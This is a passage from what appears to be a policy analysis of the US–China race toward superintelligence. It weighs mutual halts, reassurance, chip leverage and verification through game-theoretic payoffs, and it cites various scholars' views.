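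The Party may also have a different idea of resilience from Washington's. It might tighten censorship to protect its rule from persuasive foreign AI. That could make China's leaders feel safer and more willing to wait for test results, but few American officials would want to encourage tighter censorship.

If both countries follow Mazarr's advice to avoid falling behind, they will stay closely matched, and the race models suggest that such rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners. In the enmity model, parity improves safety only if it reduces fear by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

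### Agreeing not to race

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons to avoid one. If the technology could defeat any army, pursuing it could provoke a war, losing control of it could be fatal, and whoever controlled it could end democracy at home. A government that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only because it expected its rival to.

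In their example, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence. Washington thinks that finishing it carries a 10% chance of losing control of it and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it will go ahead. If an agreement with inspections cut that 20% to 5%, Washington would do better to stop.

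Reassurance would be very effective in this example, because Washington's fear of China is the only thing stopping it from being careful. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In their payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

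The answer changes if racing alone is worth more. The first row below uses their figure for that value, and the other rows use larger ones.

| Value of racing alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No amount is enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. RAND describes a study finding that the race to AGI could take this form. The disagreement over whether it would is mostly about how governments see AGI. Leaders who think a superintelligence would be hard to control should want a halt, while those who expect a controllable and very profitable system may prefer to race even against a rival they trust completely.

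A halt that both sides believed in would affect safety more directly than any of the other strategies. The ministers would have no reason to skip four months of tests if their rival had stopped building stronger systems. Their faith in the halt would depend partly on what it covered. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so countries could stop such projects without giving up civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think that AI's military and civilian uses are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or special hardware.

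Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth about current AI. The leading American companies say they are working towards AGI or superintelligence, and they sell versions of the same models to the public. A halt would probably have to limit some commercial development too. That would make a halt harder to agree on and make it easier to suspect a rival of breaking it.

Reassurance and a halt therefore depend on each other. Neither side will stop first without some trust. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state could commit to holding back only if its rival does the same, so that it would not be the only one to stop. Sabotage threats might also lead to a halt, since Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects.

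However, a halt could preserve the ranking that existed when it began. If American models were seven months ahead at that point, Beijing might worry that Washington would use the pause to prepare a final sprint once it ended. The agreement would have to reassure Beijing about how the halt would end as well as how it would work.

### Would reassurance reward an aggressive rival?

Critics of reassurance worry that it would benefit an aggressive government. If Beijing were planning to attack Taiwan, an American promise never to threaten the Party's survival would limit how much Beijing could lose. This disadvantage is real, but it is smaller if the promise leaves the United States free to defend its allies and retaliate by ordinary means.

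Leaving a rival afraid is also risky. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they were decisively losing the race to AGI. He advises offering benefits that continue only as long as the rival behaves well, so that an aggressive state would lose something by revealing its aims.

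This advice conflicts with what a frightened government wants, which is a promise that cannot be withdrawn. Washington could deal with this by making its promise about the Party's survival as hard to break as possible, while keeping benefits such as access to American technology conditional on Beijing's conduct.

### Would it give up useful leverage?

A related objection is that pressure works. In the same volume as Mueller's chapter, Brundage proposes that countries should get advanced chips only if they follow verified safety standards, and that suppliers might be able to switch the chips off remotely if a country broke the rules. A government that dropped its chip controls to show goodwill could no longer trade access to chips for better testing.

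This is a good reason to exchange chips for safety measures instead of giving them away, but not to keep Beijing afraid of losing power. China can agree to test its models for longer, but no Chinese government would negotiate its own removal, so threatening to remove it cannot win concessions. Pressure over chips also works only if Beijing expects it to ease when it complies. A remote off switch might weaken that expectation, because it would give Washington permanent leverage over Chinese data centres.

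### Could it survive an election?

An American promise about AI may have to outlast the president who made it. Beijing has reason to doubt that it would, because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal under a later president. Delaney also doubts that anything the United States did in advance would bind it once it had a decisive advantage.

How serious this is depends on how long a lead would last. A lead of about seven months, the average so far, could fit within the rest of Trump's term. But if automated research made the American lead grow quickly, the danger could last through several presidencies, and a personal promise from Trump would help little.

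Like reassurance, most of the alternatives depend on who is the American president, since a new one could withdraw from a joint halt or decline to carry out a threat of sabotage. Resilience is the main exception, because a country builds it in advance and keeps much of the benefit whoever governs its rival. A Chinese government worried about American elections would be wise to rely more on its own defences than on American promises.

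### Is it needed at all?

If AI will not give any country a decisive advantage, there may be little to reassure anyone about. Fearon thinks that AGI would give a country limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, and that fear of finishing second does not justify panic or extreme policies. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues from a tradition that favours fewer military commitments. In that tradition, a gap between great powers matters only if it is large enough to endanger the country's security, and China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence.

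A mistaken fear can shorten a test programme as much as a justified one. If Fearon is right, explaining his argument to officials in both countries might be the easiest form of reassurance, since nobody would have to trust a promise. It would work less well on leaders who mainly fear subversion.

Lonergan and Jensen's proposal also shows that a government less worried about a rival is not necessarily more careful with AI. They want the United States to worry less about China and concentrate on its own economy, and conclude that it should regulate its AI companies more lightly.
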